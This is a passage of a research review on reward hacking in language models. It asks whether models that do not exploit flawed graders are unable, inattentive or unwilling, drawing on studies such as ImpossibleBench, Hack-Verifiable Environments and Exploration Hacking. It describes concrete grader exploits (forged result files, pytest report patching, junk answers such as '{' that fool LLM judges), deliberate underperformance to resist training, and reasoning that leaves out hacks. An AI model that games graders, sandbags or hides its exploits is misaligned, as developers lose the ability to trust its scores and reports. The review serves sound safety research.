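Developers usually care more about how often a model exploits a loophole without being asked, because few users ask a model to cheat. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats it as settled that models can reward hack, but as an open question whether they would in natural conditions. If a model rarely exploits loopholes unasked, the rate at which it does so when asked helps developers interpret that result.

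### EleutherAI's comparison

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, makes one such comparison. Its test set has about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed grader, and a secure grader checks whether the code solves the problem. The easiest flaw lets any program pass if it contains a particular string in a comment. In one of the hardest, the grader computes the expected answers from the same inputs it gives the submitted code, so the code can replace those inputs with ones that have known answers.

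EleutherAI fine-tuned four models on 371 examples covering 13 of the exploit types, then tested them on the other 13. When asked for exploits, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, both open models, each found about 35 per cent of them. When not asked, GPT-OSS 20B still exploited the grader in about 25 per cent of cases, and Qwen 3 32B in under 5 per cent.

A tester who used only the ordinary prompt would have thought GPT-OSS 20B at least five times as good at exploiting graders as the other model. When asked to find exploits, the two models did about equally well, so the difference was in what they did by default. Each model still missed 65 per cent of the exploits when asked. Inability is the more likely explanation for those misses, though the models might have found some of them with more attempts.

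The smaller Qwen 3 4B never found many of the exploit types. It scored highly on one, a grader with too few tests, but only because its genuine attempts at the task had many bugs that the tests didn't catch. Counting passes alone would have recorded these accidental passes as exploits.

Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find on request. One exception was a type that EleutherAI calls "mock functionality replacement", where Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B showed some ability only after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples of other types of exploit. Before fine-tuning, their failures on request would have looked like inability.

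EleutherAI turned to fine-tuning because reinforcement learning had not worked. It had trained Qwen 3 models, mainly the 8B and 14B versions, against the flawed graders, varying the mix of exploits, the training settings, and whether the models got one attempt or several with feedback. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless explicitly prompted to look for hacks. In one run it shows, the gap between the flawed grader's scores and the secure grader's grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Much of that gap came from honest but buggy code that the flawed grader accepted.

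Without the runs that asked for hacks, those flat training curves could have been mistaken for evidence that the graders were hard to exploit. EleutherAI speculates that Qwen models tend not to generalize hacking from one problem to the next, which would explain both the slow learning and Qwen 3 32B's low rate of hacking when not asked to. The evidence for this is thin, since the two results come from models of different sizes.

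*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports an even sharper split in two other Qwen models. During training, the prompt included a sentence nudging them towards the loophole, and they exploited it almost every time. When the experimenters removed that sentence, the trained models almost never exploited the loophole. They plainly could exploit it, but the result doesn't show whether they noticed it without the nudge.

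### What a request to look changes

That uncertainty affects every comparison between models that are asked to look for flaws and models that aren't, because the request both permits an exploit and suggests that there is one to find.

EleutherAI's design has an unusual version of this problem. Every problem description contains a hint, disguised as part of a specification, a log or an error message, so even models that weren't asked to look for loopholes received one. But a model that is only trying to solve the problem may overlook an odd line in a log that a model looking for flaws would read closely. The 30-point gap for Qwen 3 32B could therefore come from reluctance, inattention or both.

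An experimenter can separate the two by giving the hint and the permission independently. In the date-grader example, the hint alone would be "the test results are saved to a writable file in this folder", and the permission alone would be "any method of getting full marks is acceptable".

The rates in the table below are invented. One model notices the writable file in 5 per cent of attempts and, when it does, uses it 90 per cent of the time. Another notices it in 90 per cent of attempts but then uses it 5 per cent of the time. A hint raises the chance of noticing to 90 per cent, and permission raises the chance of use to 90 per cent. The third model always fails when it tries to use the file.

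| Model | Ordinary prompt | Hint only | Permission only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely notices the file | 4.5% | 81% | 4.5% | 81% |
| Notices it but usually declines | 4.5% | 4.5% | 81% | 81% |
| Cannot carry out the exploit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The inattentive model and the reluctant one differ only in the middle columns, so the usual comparison, which uses only the first and last, cannot distinguish them.

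In real prompts, a hint about a loophole can sound like an invitation to use it, and permission to use "any method" suggests that there are methods worth finding. One remedy is to combine the hint with a ban, such as "the results file is writable, but do not change it". A model that then exploits the file has disobeyed. If it leaves the file alone, it may still lack the skill to exploit it, but it was told that the file was writable.

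No study described in this section gave the same models all four kinds of prompt in one experiment, but several ran parts of it.

### Hints without permission

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted exploits in text games by giving the model a simulated filesystem alongside each game. In Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word from coloured clues, one of the files contains the answer. The model can also read the game's source code, which has a bug that completes too-short guesses with letters from the secret word. Software flags a hack whenever the model reads the answer file or triggers the bug, so nobody has to judge the transcripts.

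In one experiment, researchers hid a file containing the Wordle answer at six levels of difficulty and ran each model 30 times per level. At the easiest level, the prompt told the model where the file was. At the next, the file was in the model's home folder among decoys, and the model had to list the folder's contents to see it. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 read the file in every run at the easiest level and in none at any harder level.

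Listing a folder takes one short command, so inability is a poor explanation for the failures at the second level. The models also didn't refuse to read the answer once their instructions gave its location, though they may have taken this as permission to open the file. They mostly resemble the inattentive model in the table, but they weren't oblivious in every game. In a wider test across 11 games, with the file one folder deep, Qwen3.6-plus read it in 12 per cent of runs.

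In a second experiment, GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played ten Wordle games in a row, with a memory of earlier games, and repeated this 20 times. They often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they first opened the answer file. After that, they almost always opened it again. If a tester had stopped after the first game, insufficient search would have produced many more runs in which the model never opened the file.

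The jump to near certainty after the first hack fits a model that was willing all along and needed to find the file. If the model had noticed the file every time and chosen to use it in one game out of ten, its rate should have stayed at about one in ten. There are two other explanations. After one hack, the model can see its own earlier action in its memory and may continue the pattern. Also, some runs may have been more prone to hacking from the start, and a first hack is most likely in those runs. An experimenter could test whether the model is continuing a pattern by putting the file's location into the memory without any record of the model having used it.

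Roth and colleagues also changed the instructions but kept the planted exploits the same. In all five models they tested, the hack rate fell when the prompt told the model to follow the rules, and fell further when it explicitly banned hacks, but it didn't reach zero. Promises of reward and threats of replacement made little difference, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked less under the threats. For most models and games, making the game harder raised the hack rate.

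They argue that the hacks are deliberate, because capable models are less likely to break a rule by accident and a model that uses the same hack game after game is unlikely to be doing so by chance. The models also often describe the exploit in their written reasoning before using it. In Tower of Hanoi, where a player may not put a larger disk on a smaller one, OpenAI's o3 wrote that it could "cheat by making direct moves".

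This is good evidence that the models meant to do what they did, but weaker evidence that they knew it was wrong, particularly for the answer file. The standard prompt included an instruction to play by the game's rules, but it also mentioned the models' access to the user's files without specifying which were off limits. Roth and colleagues accept that a model may open a file out of curiosity and a weak model may trigger a bug by mistake.

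*Mapping the Exploitation Surface* (Mouzouni, 2026) tested many more wordings. The models had to write a simple function, such as one that sorts a list, and the test program would report full marks if it found a particular override file. All 37 prompts in the main experiment included an instruction to respect all rules, and they differed in only one other sentence. Each model got about 50 trials per prompt.

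Claude Sonnet 4 exploited the flaw in 0 to 2 per cent of trials with an ordinary prompt. The rate was 18 per cent with an instruction to check for hidden files, about 40 per cent with a description of the task as a puzzle that might have hidden clues, and zero with an instruction to list every file on the system. Mouzouni concludes that the model saw the override file but ignored it because using it wasn't part of the task described in the prompt.

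The measurements can't confirm this. Mouzouni's software counted an exploit whenever a command contained a word such as "override" or "skip". As Mouzouni acknowledges, it could not record that a model had found the file and left it alone. The same rule would also count a model that only opened the file after being told to check hidden files, so some of the 18 per cent may reflect obedience to that instruction rather than exploitation.

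GPT-4.1 produced no exploits in 1,850 trials. Mouzouni argues that inability doesn't explain this because the model solved every programming task, but sorting a list is much easier than tracing how a test program can be fooled. GPT-4.1 also never looked outside the task folder, even when the prompt told it to, so we can learn little from these trials about what it would have done if it had found the file.

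Another kind of hint is a working example. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, gave models a library of a teammate's earlier solutions that had passed the tests. Many had passed because they included a configuration file that made failed tests show up as passes. When given ten such solutions for a new task, Claude Opus 4.7 submitted a confirmed hack 85 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 77 per cent. GPT-5.5 did so 0.4 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B never did.

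Hu and colleagues say that a low rate can mean that a model's safety training worked or that the model had trouble recognising or implementing the trick. Disinclination explains GPT-5.5's low rate much better than inability does, because the model is a strong programmer and had the code in front of it. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations for Llama 3.3 70B, because nobody asked that model to use the trick. The high rates are ambiguous too, because a shared library of accepted solutions implies that the team approves of those solutions.

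### Permission with the loophole in plain view

The alternative is to make the opportunity obvious to every model and vary only what the prompt allows. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) does roughly this by changing the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written task. For example, if the correct answer to a test case is 2, the altered test might require 3. Any program that passes must violate the specification, so the pass rate is the cheating rate. The model can read the tests and can cheat in several ways, such as editing them or writing code that returns the wrong answer for that one case.

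One experiment compared four prompts on 103 programming problems. All four banned editing the tests. The loosest told the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests, while the strictest told it to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. GPT-5's cheating rate was 92 per cent with the loosest prompt and 1 per cent with the strictest. For o3, another OpenAI model, the rate fell from over 85 per cent to 33 per cent.

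The wording made no statistically significant difference to how well the models did on the original, solvable problems, so the strict prompt hadn't made them worse programmers. A tester who had used only the strict prompt would have seen GPT-5 cheat about once in 100 tasks and might have attributed the low rate to inability. The confound is also reversed here, because cheating fell even though the strict prompt gave the model more information by warning that the tests might be flawed.

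The stricter prompt had a smaller effect on a second set of 349 tasks, taken from real software projects. GPT-5 cheated on 66 per cent of them with a looser prompt and 54 per cent with a strict one. Adding an option to flag the task for a human reduced cheating more, from 54 to 9 per cent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 per cent for o3, although Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Part of the drop may have occurred because flagging a task ended the run, which left no further chance to cheat.

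How often models cheat also depends on opportunity. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the models, cheating fell almost to zero. Making the tests read-only stopped the models from editing them but not from cheating in other ways. It reduced cheating most in Claude Opus 4.1, which had relied mainly on editing. GPT-4.1 never touched Mouzouni's override file but occasionally cheated in *ImpossibleBench*, where it didn't have to look for the opportunity.

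Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on the altered versions of easier tasks, whereas Roth and colleagues found signs that harder tasks led to more cheating. Zhong and colleagues suggest that on a complicated project even a shortcut requires the model to understand the code. Difficulty can therefore increase both the incentive to cheat and the skill needed to do it, and its effect on cheating depends on which grows faster.

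In one set of reinforcement learning runs, Hu and colleagues gave four small open models prompts that all described three ways to fool a flawed grader, which rewarded hacks throughout. Five versions of the prompt ranged from "please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" to a warning that only dangerously misaligned AIs would do so. Prohibitions delayed hacking and modestly reduced it, but by the end almost every passing submission was a hack under every prompt. The reluctance that an instruction produces can evidently fade when training rewards the opposite behavior.

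The nearest evidence on permission without a hint comes from exploratory runs that Mouzouni did before the main experiment. The prompts dropped the instruction to respect rules and described a character who would do anything to succeed. In one comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 used the bypass in 8 of 30 runs, against 0 of 30 with an ordinary prompt. In another, the bypass rate was 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, 80 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and zero for two small models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano. The small models' failures are consistent with inability, although neither model had a hint. Mouzouni warns against combining these runs statistically with the main experiment because the prompts and tasks differed.

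An experimenter can also keep the request the same and vary what the model is told about the code. *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test where every prompt asks how an attacker could exploit a piece of code. One version states that the code has a vulnerability, another names the type, and a third leaves the model to decide whether there is one. A similar test on a grader would show how much of a model's success when asked to find a flaw comes from being told that one exists.

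*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) avoids hints. It trained models on synthetic documents about which of two Python coding styles the grader prefers, then measured how far the models' own code shifted towards that style. Models that had previously learned to reward hack generally shifted more than the original models. The documents never mentioned an exploit, so they couldn't have caused the shift by pointing one out. However, the shift measures a general eagerness to please the grader, and a model might change its coding style for a grader without being willing to forge results.

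### Understanding a flaw without using it

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, measured models' understanding of loopholes separately from their use of them. They trained seven open models on programming problems with a flawed grader built on pytest, a common tool for testing Python code. A program could fool the grader by returning an object that evaluates as equal to whatever the grader compares it with, quitting before any test could fail, or adding a file that changed how pytest reported the results. The models saw only the programming problem, with no mention of the tests or the flaws.

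To measure understanding, Beigi and colleagues showed the model a problem with a finished solution that fooled the grader. They asked whether the solution was correct, whether a limited grader would accept it, and how it might pass without solving the problem. Two other language models scored each answer from 0 to 5. The understanding score is the share of these solutions for which all three answers scored at least 4. The hack rate is the share of the model's own submissions that scored at least 80 per cent with the flawed grader and under 10 per cent with a complete one.

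In the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the understanding score rose before the hack rate. The score passed 0.35 at about step 124 of training, and the hack rate reached a sustained 25 per cent at about step 164. Some saved copies of the model already had high understanding scores but hacked less than 5 per cent of the time, so they would have seemed safe to someone who looked only at behaviour. After 20 more training steps, their hack rate averaged 37 per cent.

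The most useful result for interpreting a record with no exploits came from changing the grader. At about step 180, when the model was hacking 40 per cent of the time and its understanding score was 0.74, Beigi and colleagues copied it and continued training with the complete grader. The hack rate dropped to 6 per cent within 20 steps and later to 3 per cent, while the understanding score stayed at about 0.73. When they brought back the flawed grader, hacking returned to 25 per cent in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The low hack rate under the complete grader therefore reflected disinclination rather than inability, and the disinclination did not last once the flawed grader returned.

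The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, shows the other pattern. It rarely understood the exploits when it saw them (an understanding score of 0.10) and rarely used them (a hack rate of 8 per cent at the end of training).

Llama 3 8B Instruct's results are harder to explain. It had the highest understanding score in a comparison of model families, 0.82, but its hack rate of 48 per cent was below those of the other instruction-tuned models. Beigi and colleagues think its safety training partly suppressed the hacking. Another possibility is that it could recognise a finished exploit more easily than it could invent one. EleutherAI's finding that Llama models were significantly worse than Qwen models at finding exploits on request fits this second explanation, though the tasks were different.

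The test gives the model a complete exploit and asks how it might work, so a high score shows that the model can understand the exploit, but not whether it would have thought of it while solving the problem. This limit applies to the method in general, but it matters little for the Qwen model that stopped hacking, because that model had already been producing its own exploits.

### Whether written reasoning shows a refusal

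A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it noticed an exploit and declined to use it. In one of Roth and colleagues' Wordle games, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked out that the game filled in short guesses with letters from the secret word. It rejected the trick because it broke the rules, and went back to guessing with one attempt left. In the same passage, it wrote that it was also looking into where the game stored the secret word. In a different run, it found the same bug and decided to use it.

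A passage like this is good evidence that the model noticed the flaw, because it describes how the flaw works. It is weaker evidence of how the model will behave next time. If the reasoning doesn't mention a flaw, the model may still have noticed it.

Hu and colleagues checked the reasoning that accompanied confirmed hacks, where the submitted code shows what the model did. With prompts that banned hacking, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B left the trick out of its reasoning about 95 per cent of the time or more. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B often presented the trick as legitimate, including in 61 per cent of its hacks under the sternest prompt. In multiple-choice questions, the 7B model still identified quitting the tests early as a reward hack, but when asked about doing so itself, it tended to describe quitting early as a way of preventing reward hacking. Gemma 3 12B, trained in the same way, openly acknowledged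 about 90 per cent of its hacks, so how much the reasoning reveals depends on the model.

If reasoning often leaves out exploits that a model used, it probably also leaves out some that the model noticed but didn't use. When Beigi and colleagues questioned the model directly, in about a third of cases it gave an explanation of how an exploit worked that was missing from its ordinary reasoning.

Experimenters can detect an exploit that a model uses without relying on its reasoning. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes models trained on problems with loopholes, including maths problems with the answer hidden in the prompt. To find out whether a model was copying the answer, the experimenters removed the answer or replaced it with a wrong one, and the hacking model then failed. This test doesn't work for exploits that a model declines, because removing a loophole it wasn't using doesn't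 change its behaviour, whether or not it had noticed the loophole.

Experimenters could ask the model afterwards whether it noticed the flaw, but the question might draw attention to it. Beigi and colleagues also looked for signs of understanding in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Simple detectors distinguished high from low understanding well, with an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.90. But they took those readings just after the model had read their questions, with the finished solution in its context. A detector meant to catch a model noticing a flaw and not exploiting it would have to work during the ordinary task, when the prompt doesn't mention the grader's flaws.

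## Training experiments on loopholes missed and abilities withheld

A model can find a loophole through reinforcement learning without anyone asking it to. In the date example, it would learn to exploit the writable results file only if it forged the file by chance in a rollout, the grader scored that rollout above others, and the update made forgery more likely.

Suppose one rollout in a million forges the file. If rollouts are independent, the chance that at least one of n rollouts does so is

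1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n

An exploit that occurs in one in a million rollouts has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 rollouts, and a chance of over 99.99 per cent in 10 million. Small experiments are closer to the lower figure. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) used runs of 300 steps with 256 rollouts per step, or 76,800 in total, so each run would have only about a 7 per cent chance of including such an exploit.

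Finding an exploit once may not be enough for a model to learn it, either. Ten million rollouts would include ten forgeries on average, or one every 3,900 steps at 256 rollouts per step. Later updates could undo whatever the model learned from a single forgery. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, models collected between 234 and 804 rewards from a loophole before they exploited it regularly.

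### Why equal rewards teach nothing

A popular training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several rollouts for the same prompt and compares their rewards. It gives each rollout an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose one of eight attempts at the date task forges the file and scores 1, while the other seven fail and score 0. The forgery's advantage is about 2.5 and each failure's is about −0.35, so training pushes the model strongly towards forging.

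If all eight attempts score 0, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Verma (2026) calls this problem "advantage collapse" and devotes two chapters to it in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training runs that went wrong.

A group where all eight attempts score 1 has no effect on training either, even if one of them forged the file. A model that can already write the date function could find the loophole by chance many times without learning to use it, because forgery scores no better than honest work. A clean training record on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that the grader is sound.

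### Predicting which loophole a model exploits first

Some developers use a language model to judge whether answers to maths problems match the correct ones. These judges sometimes accept answers with no mathematics in them, such as a single "{" or the words "Thought process:". In earlier work, Huang and colleagues found that a model in training exploited one judge but not the less accurate judge the first was built from, although the less accurate one also accepted many junk answers.

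Lyu and colleagues tested seven judges on 14 families of junk answer, including random characters, fake system notices and unsupported claims that the answer is correct. For each judge and family, they calculated

exposure = rollouts per step × propensity × false-positive rate

Here, propensity is the share of the model's responses that belong to the family, measured from 4,000 samples for each pairing of starting model and problem set. The false-positive rate is the share of 471 maths problems on which the judge accepts a typical junk answer from that family. Exposure is therefore the expected number of rewarded junk answers per step at the start of training. It has the same form as the three-factor formula for expected exploits.

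In one run, for example, the model claimed in 2.16 per cent of responses that it had checked its answer with an advanced algorithm. The judge accepted this claim of authority on 61 per cent of problems, so its exposure was 256 × 0.0216 × 0.61, or about 3.4. Another family asserts that a proof exists without giving one. Its false-positive rate was higher, at 90 per cent, but it appeared in only 0.39 per cent of responses, so its exposure was about 0.9. The model exploited the claim of authority first.

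#### A flawed judge with a clean record

The model in these experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote junk answers by itself. Only 19 of 174,760 responses belonged to any of the 14 families. Even if the judge had accepted all of them, exposure would have been under 0.03.

Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with junk, so that they could see exploitation within 300 steps. In the main runs, each family made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 per cent of the examples. They rotated the families through these shares so that a family's propensity did not depend on how often the judges accepted it.

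Three runs used the most vulnerable of the four main judges and had no junk in the fine-tuning data. The model did not exploit the judge in any of them. In the three matching runs with junk, it exploited the judge every time.

The clean runs are a case of insufficient search, because the model hadn't produced enough junk for training to reinforce. Inability cannot explain them, since any language model can write "{", and there is no sign of reluctance. A developer who saw only these runs could have trusted a judge that accepts one kind of junk on 90 per cent of problems.

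#### How well exposure predicted the result

Lyu and colleagues recorded every exposure score before training. For each family, they tracked the share of test answers that belonged to it, were wrong and fooled the judge. They counted the family as exploited when that share rose by at least five percentage points and stayed there for two checks in a row. This happened in 12 of the 33 main runs that used junk in fine-tuning.

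They did ten more runs to test the predictions in harder conditions. In four, a rule rejected one family of junk, as if a developer had patched that flaw. The other six used models fine-tuned on only two families, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors pointed to different families. In these six, junk made up 3 to 3.8 per cent of the fine-tuning data, compared with about a quarter in the main runs.

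The table shows how often each score picked the family that the model exploited first. The last column gives each score's AUROC for telling exploited families from unexploited ones in the 24 main runs with the first four judges.

| Score | Main runs (12) | Patched runs (4) | Two-family runs (6) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 3 | 6 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0.937 |
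| Propensity alone | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.847 |

In five of the 12 main runs, the family the model exploited first had neither the highest propensity nor the highest false-positive rate. Exposure is clearly the best of the three scores at picking the first exploit. Its advantage in AUROC is smaller because most families have a false-positive rate near zero with some judges, and any score that includes this rate can rule those families out.

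The judges' accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to how exploitable they were. Ranking the less accurate judges as more exploitable gave an AUROC of 0.379, which is worse than guessing. In Huang and colleagues' puzzle, for example, the model exploited the more accurate of the two judges in all three runs on hard problems, and the less accurate one in only one run. The more accurate judge accepted "{" on 63 per cent of problems, compared with 13 per cent for the other.

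Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, the starting step was roughly 280 divided by the exposure, so a family with an exposure of 4 took about half as long as one with an exposure of 2. No family with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in these runs.

If the same relation held at much lower exposures, the original model would have needed around 10,000 steps to exploit a judge that accepted all its junk. The sampling before training could also have missed a family altogether. By the rule of three, a family that appears in none of 4,000 samples could still make up as much as 0.075 per cent of responses, which is an exposure of 0.19. At that exposure, the relation gives about 1,600 steps. Both estimates go far beyond the 300 steps that anyone tested. A model that got better at maths during that training would have less to gain from junk, so it might never exploit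 the judge.

#### Where the predictions failed

Exposure describes the model at the start of training, so it doesn't show what happens after the first exploit. In the run with the claim of authority, the model began exploiting that family at step 50. The family that asserts a proof had a starting exposure of only 0.9, but it became established at step 70 and had replaced the first family by step 300. The same thing happened in two other two-family runs.

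GRPO rewards a response for beating its group's average. At first, the judge accepted about a fifth of all responses but 61 per cent of those that made one particular claim, so responses with that claim scored well above average. Once most responses made that claim, the average rose, and only a kind of response with a higher acceptance rate could beat the average. Low exposure to a loophole at the start therefore does not guarantee that it will stay unused.

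Averages also explain why the model exploited judges only on hard problems. The original model had solved each hard problem once or twice in eight attempts, and each easy one five to seven times. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19 to 23 per cent of responses to hard problems and 61 to 67 per cent of those to easy ones. An accepted junk answer therefore had about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one. On easy problems, families with exposures as high as 9.4 never took hold. The two sets of problems also came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast.

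Exposure picked the wrong family in one of the four patched runs, for a related reason. It picked the fake system notice, which the judge accepted on 30 per cent of problems. But the judge already accepted 26 per cent of all responses, so the notice had almost no advantage, and a different family took hold. Lyu and colleagues also tried a score that subtracts the average acceptance rate. It raised the AUROC to 0.993 but still picked the wrong family in this run.

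Blocking one loophole helped very little. In the two runs where the rule rejected the first family the model had originally exploited, the model began exploiting another only 10 and 20 steps later than it had begun exploiting the first.

These results come from one small model, short runs and 14 families that researchers already knew about. Researchers can't use exposure to rank a loophole that nobody has listed, because calculating it requires showing the judge an example. Deliberate fine-tuning on junk may also differ from how such behaviour arises naturally, although *Countdown-Code* found that cheating returned in later reinforcement learning even when only 1 per cent of the fine-tuning examples showed cheating.

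### When a model avoids reward on purpose

A model might also deliberately keep a high-scoring behaviour out of its rollouts. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) define exploration hacking as an agent strategically altering its exploration during reinforcement learning to influence the result. They focus mostly on abilities that developers want training to bring out. For example, a developer might train a model on hazardous biology questions to estimate how much harm it could do. If the model avoided correct answers, training would have nothing to reinforce and the developer would underestimate the danger.

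Declining to exploit a grader has the same effect on training as withholding biology answers. Developers would welcome the restraint and worry about the withheld answers, but in both cases the training record does not show something the model can do.

#### Telling a hidden ability from an absent one

Jang and colleagues' formal definition has two conditions. The model must almost never produce the target behaviour on some meaningful part of the training prompts. It must also have the latent capability to produce it, which they judge by whether either of these exists:

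- a prompt with a similar meaning that makes the model produce the behaviour with substantial probability; or
- a model with nearby weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that produces the behaviour on the original prompts with substantial probability.

The condition on latent capability distinguishes inability from disinclination. If rewording the date task or briefly fine-tuning the model makes it forge the file, it already had the ability. Redwood Research's definition of capability as an upper bound on a risk score isn't meant to make this distinction.

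Jang and colleagues offer the two tests as possible heuristics and don't specify how near "nearby" is. The distance matters because enough training can give a model abilities it never had. If a model codes at expert level after a few updates, it probably already had the ability, but thousands of updates may have taught it the skill.

The formal conditions also don't mention intent, although the informal definition does. Lyu and colleagues' original model almost never answered "{", but it presumably would have if a prompt had asked for a single brace. It would then meet both conditions for that behaviour without having avoided it on purpose. Meeting the conditions shows that a model has an ability and doesn't use it, but explaining why requires other evidence.

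#### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried different methods of recovering the hidden ability without the password. Because they knew how well each model could perform, they could measure how much of its ability each method recovered.

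They say that a model "exhibits" a capability if it does the task well on a representative set of inputs, and "possesses" it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt must not supply the ability itself. For example, it can ask a model to translate French like a professional, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. This definition excludes abilities that appear only after fine-tuning, which Jang and colleagues' test of nearby weights would include.

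Fine-tuning on a single good example often restored most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Examples from one subject also often restored performance in others, in some cases even when each subject had a different password.

Reinforcement learning without examples often worked too, but it depended on how well the locked model explored. It recovered most of the coding ability but did worse on maths, where the weak model was so bad that its imitator rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce. Greenblatt and colleagues warned that real models with hidden abilities might explore even less than theirs.

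#### Models that resisted training

Jang and colleagues built models to resist reinforcement learning and tested them on biosecurity questions and programming tasks. Several kept underperforming throughout training that rewarded correct answers, while performing normally on other tasks. Other versions failed to resist and recovered much of their performance. The same training improved ordinary models, so the procedure worked.

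Fine-tuning on example solutions soon restored the hidden ability, even in models that had resisted reinforcement learning. The examples supplied the correct behaviour, so the models didn't have to produce it themselves first. Jang and colleagues treat this as a basic check, because a developer testing for a dangerous ability may not have good examples to train on. This problem is worse for an undiscovered exploit, because nobody can write an example of it.

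Jang and colleagues also found ways to detect the resistance. Another language model, reading only the final outputs, could usually tell the resisting models from smaller models that were bad at the task. Adding moderate random noise to the weights temporarily improved the resisting models' scores on tasks where they were holding back, but lowered their scores on other tasks. A model with no hidden ability should get worse on everything. The researchers caution that their models were relatively easy to catch because the models reasoned openly about underperforming.

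The experiments show that models can resist training if someone builds them to, but they don't show that ordinary models do. When Jang and colleagues gave current leading models enough information about their training, some reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration. That test involved no training, so it couldn't show whether any of them would have sustained the suppression during training.

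### How a behaviour survives training without a strategy

Brown, Kirch and colleagues, several of whom are also on Jang's team, argue that an unwanted behaviour can survive reinforcement learning even if the model isn't trying to protect it. They divide the process that normally removes a behaviour into five stages, and the behaviour can survive if any one of them fails. Their main example is a model that gives wrong answers to biology questions it could answer correctly.

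- Opportunity: training has to include prompts that bring out the behaviour. A model that never gets a biology question can't learn to stop withholding the answers.
- Failed execution: the model has to slip sometimes and answer correctly. If it withholds the answer every time, there is nothing better to reinforce.
- Reward change: the slip has to change the reward. A grader that can't tell right answers from wrong ones gives the model no reason to change.
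- Update: the algorithm has to turn the higher reward into a change in the model. With GRPO, this fails if every rollout in the group happens to get the same reward.
- Generalisation: the change has to carry over to other prompts. If the model improves only on the question where it slipped, it will go on withholding other answers.

The same stages can describe how an exploit goes unfound, if we treat honest work as the behaviour that survives and a rollout that uses the loophole as the "slip". Perhaps no training task runs in the folder with the results file (opportunity), or no rollout ever writes to the file (failed execution). Honest attempts may already get full marks (reward change). Many algorithms limit how far one batch of rollouts can move the model, so a rare forgery could have almost no effect (update). Or the model might learn to forge results for one date format and keep working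 honestly on the rest (generalisation).

Lyu and colleagues' runs without junk in the fine-tuning data failed at the second stage because the model almost never produced a junk answer. Their runs on easy problems mostly failed at the third stage because junk answers did little better than honest ones. If EleutherAI is right to guess that its Qwen models learned slowly because hacking one problem didn't carry over to the next, those models failed at the fifth stage.

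Brown and colleagues arrived at the five stages after misreading one of their own experiments. They had trained AI debaters to argue in front of an AI judge and prompted them to give wrong answers to health questions. The wrong answers persisted during training, which the researchers took for successful exploration hacking. But the transcripts showed that the debaters often revealed what they were doing and that the judge lowered their scores for it. Training also made the models follow the instruction less and less.

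Training failed because progress did not generalise between health questions and other questions when the instruction to give wrong answers was present. Without that instruction, progress on either kind of question carried over to the other. Health questions appeared only occasionally in training, so the debaters improved on them extremely slowly. Changing the mix of training questions gradually weakened the behaviour.

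These debaters were following an instruction to underperform, so their underperformance was intentional. The experiment shows that the behaviour can persist even when models do it unskilfully, since the debaters made frequent mistakes and the judge penalised them. Lyu and colleagues' runs without junk are a better example of a model missing rewards without any strategy.

Brown and colleagues also warn that if training penalises only clumsy attempts at a bad behaviour, the model may learn to do it more subtly instead of less often. The number of detected exploits could fall in either case.

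### What a flat reward curve can tell

When the reward stays at zero for a whole run, developers can put a fairly precise upper limit on the starting model's success rate. Zero rewards produce no updates, so every rollout comes from the same model. The rule of three therefore suits such a run better than it suits an adaptive fuzzer, whose chance of success changes as it searches. For example, if a run of 300 steps with 256 rollouts each never earned a reward, the model's success rate would be below about one in 25,600 with 95 per cent confidence, as long as the rollouts were independent.

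That limit doesn't show whether different training would succeed. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a small model a map of ten paths, each ten points long, leading out from a centre, and asked for the route to the end of one path. They trained it with a standard algorithm and with three others meant to help when rewards are scarce, but its reward stayed at zero with all four.

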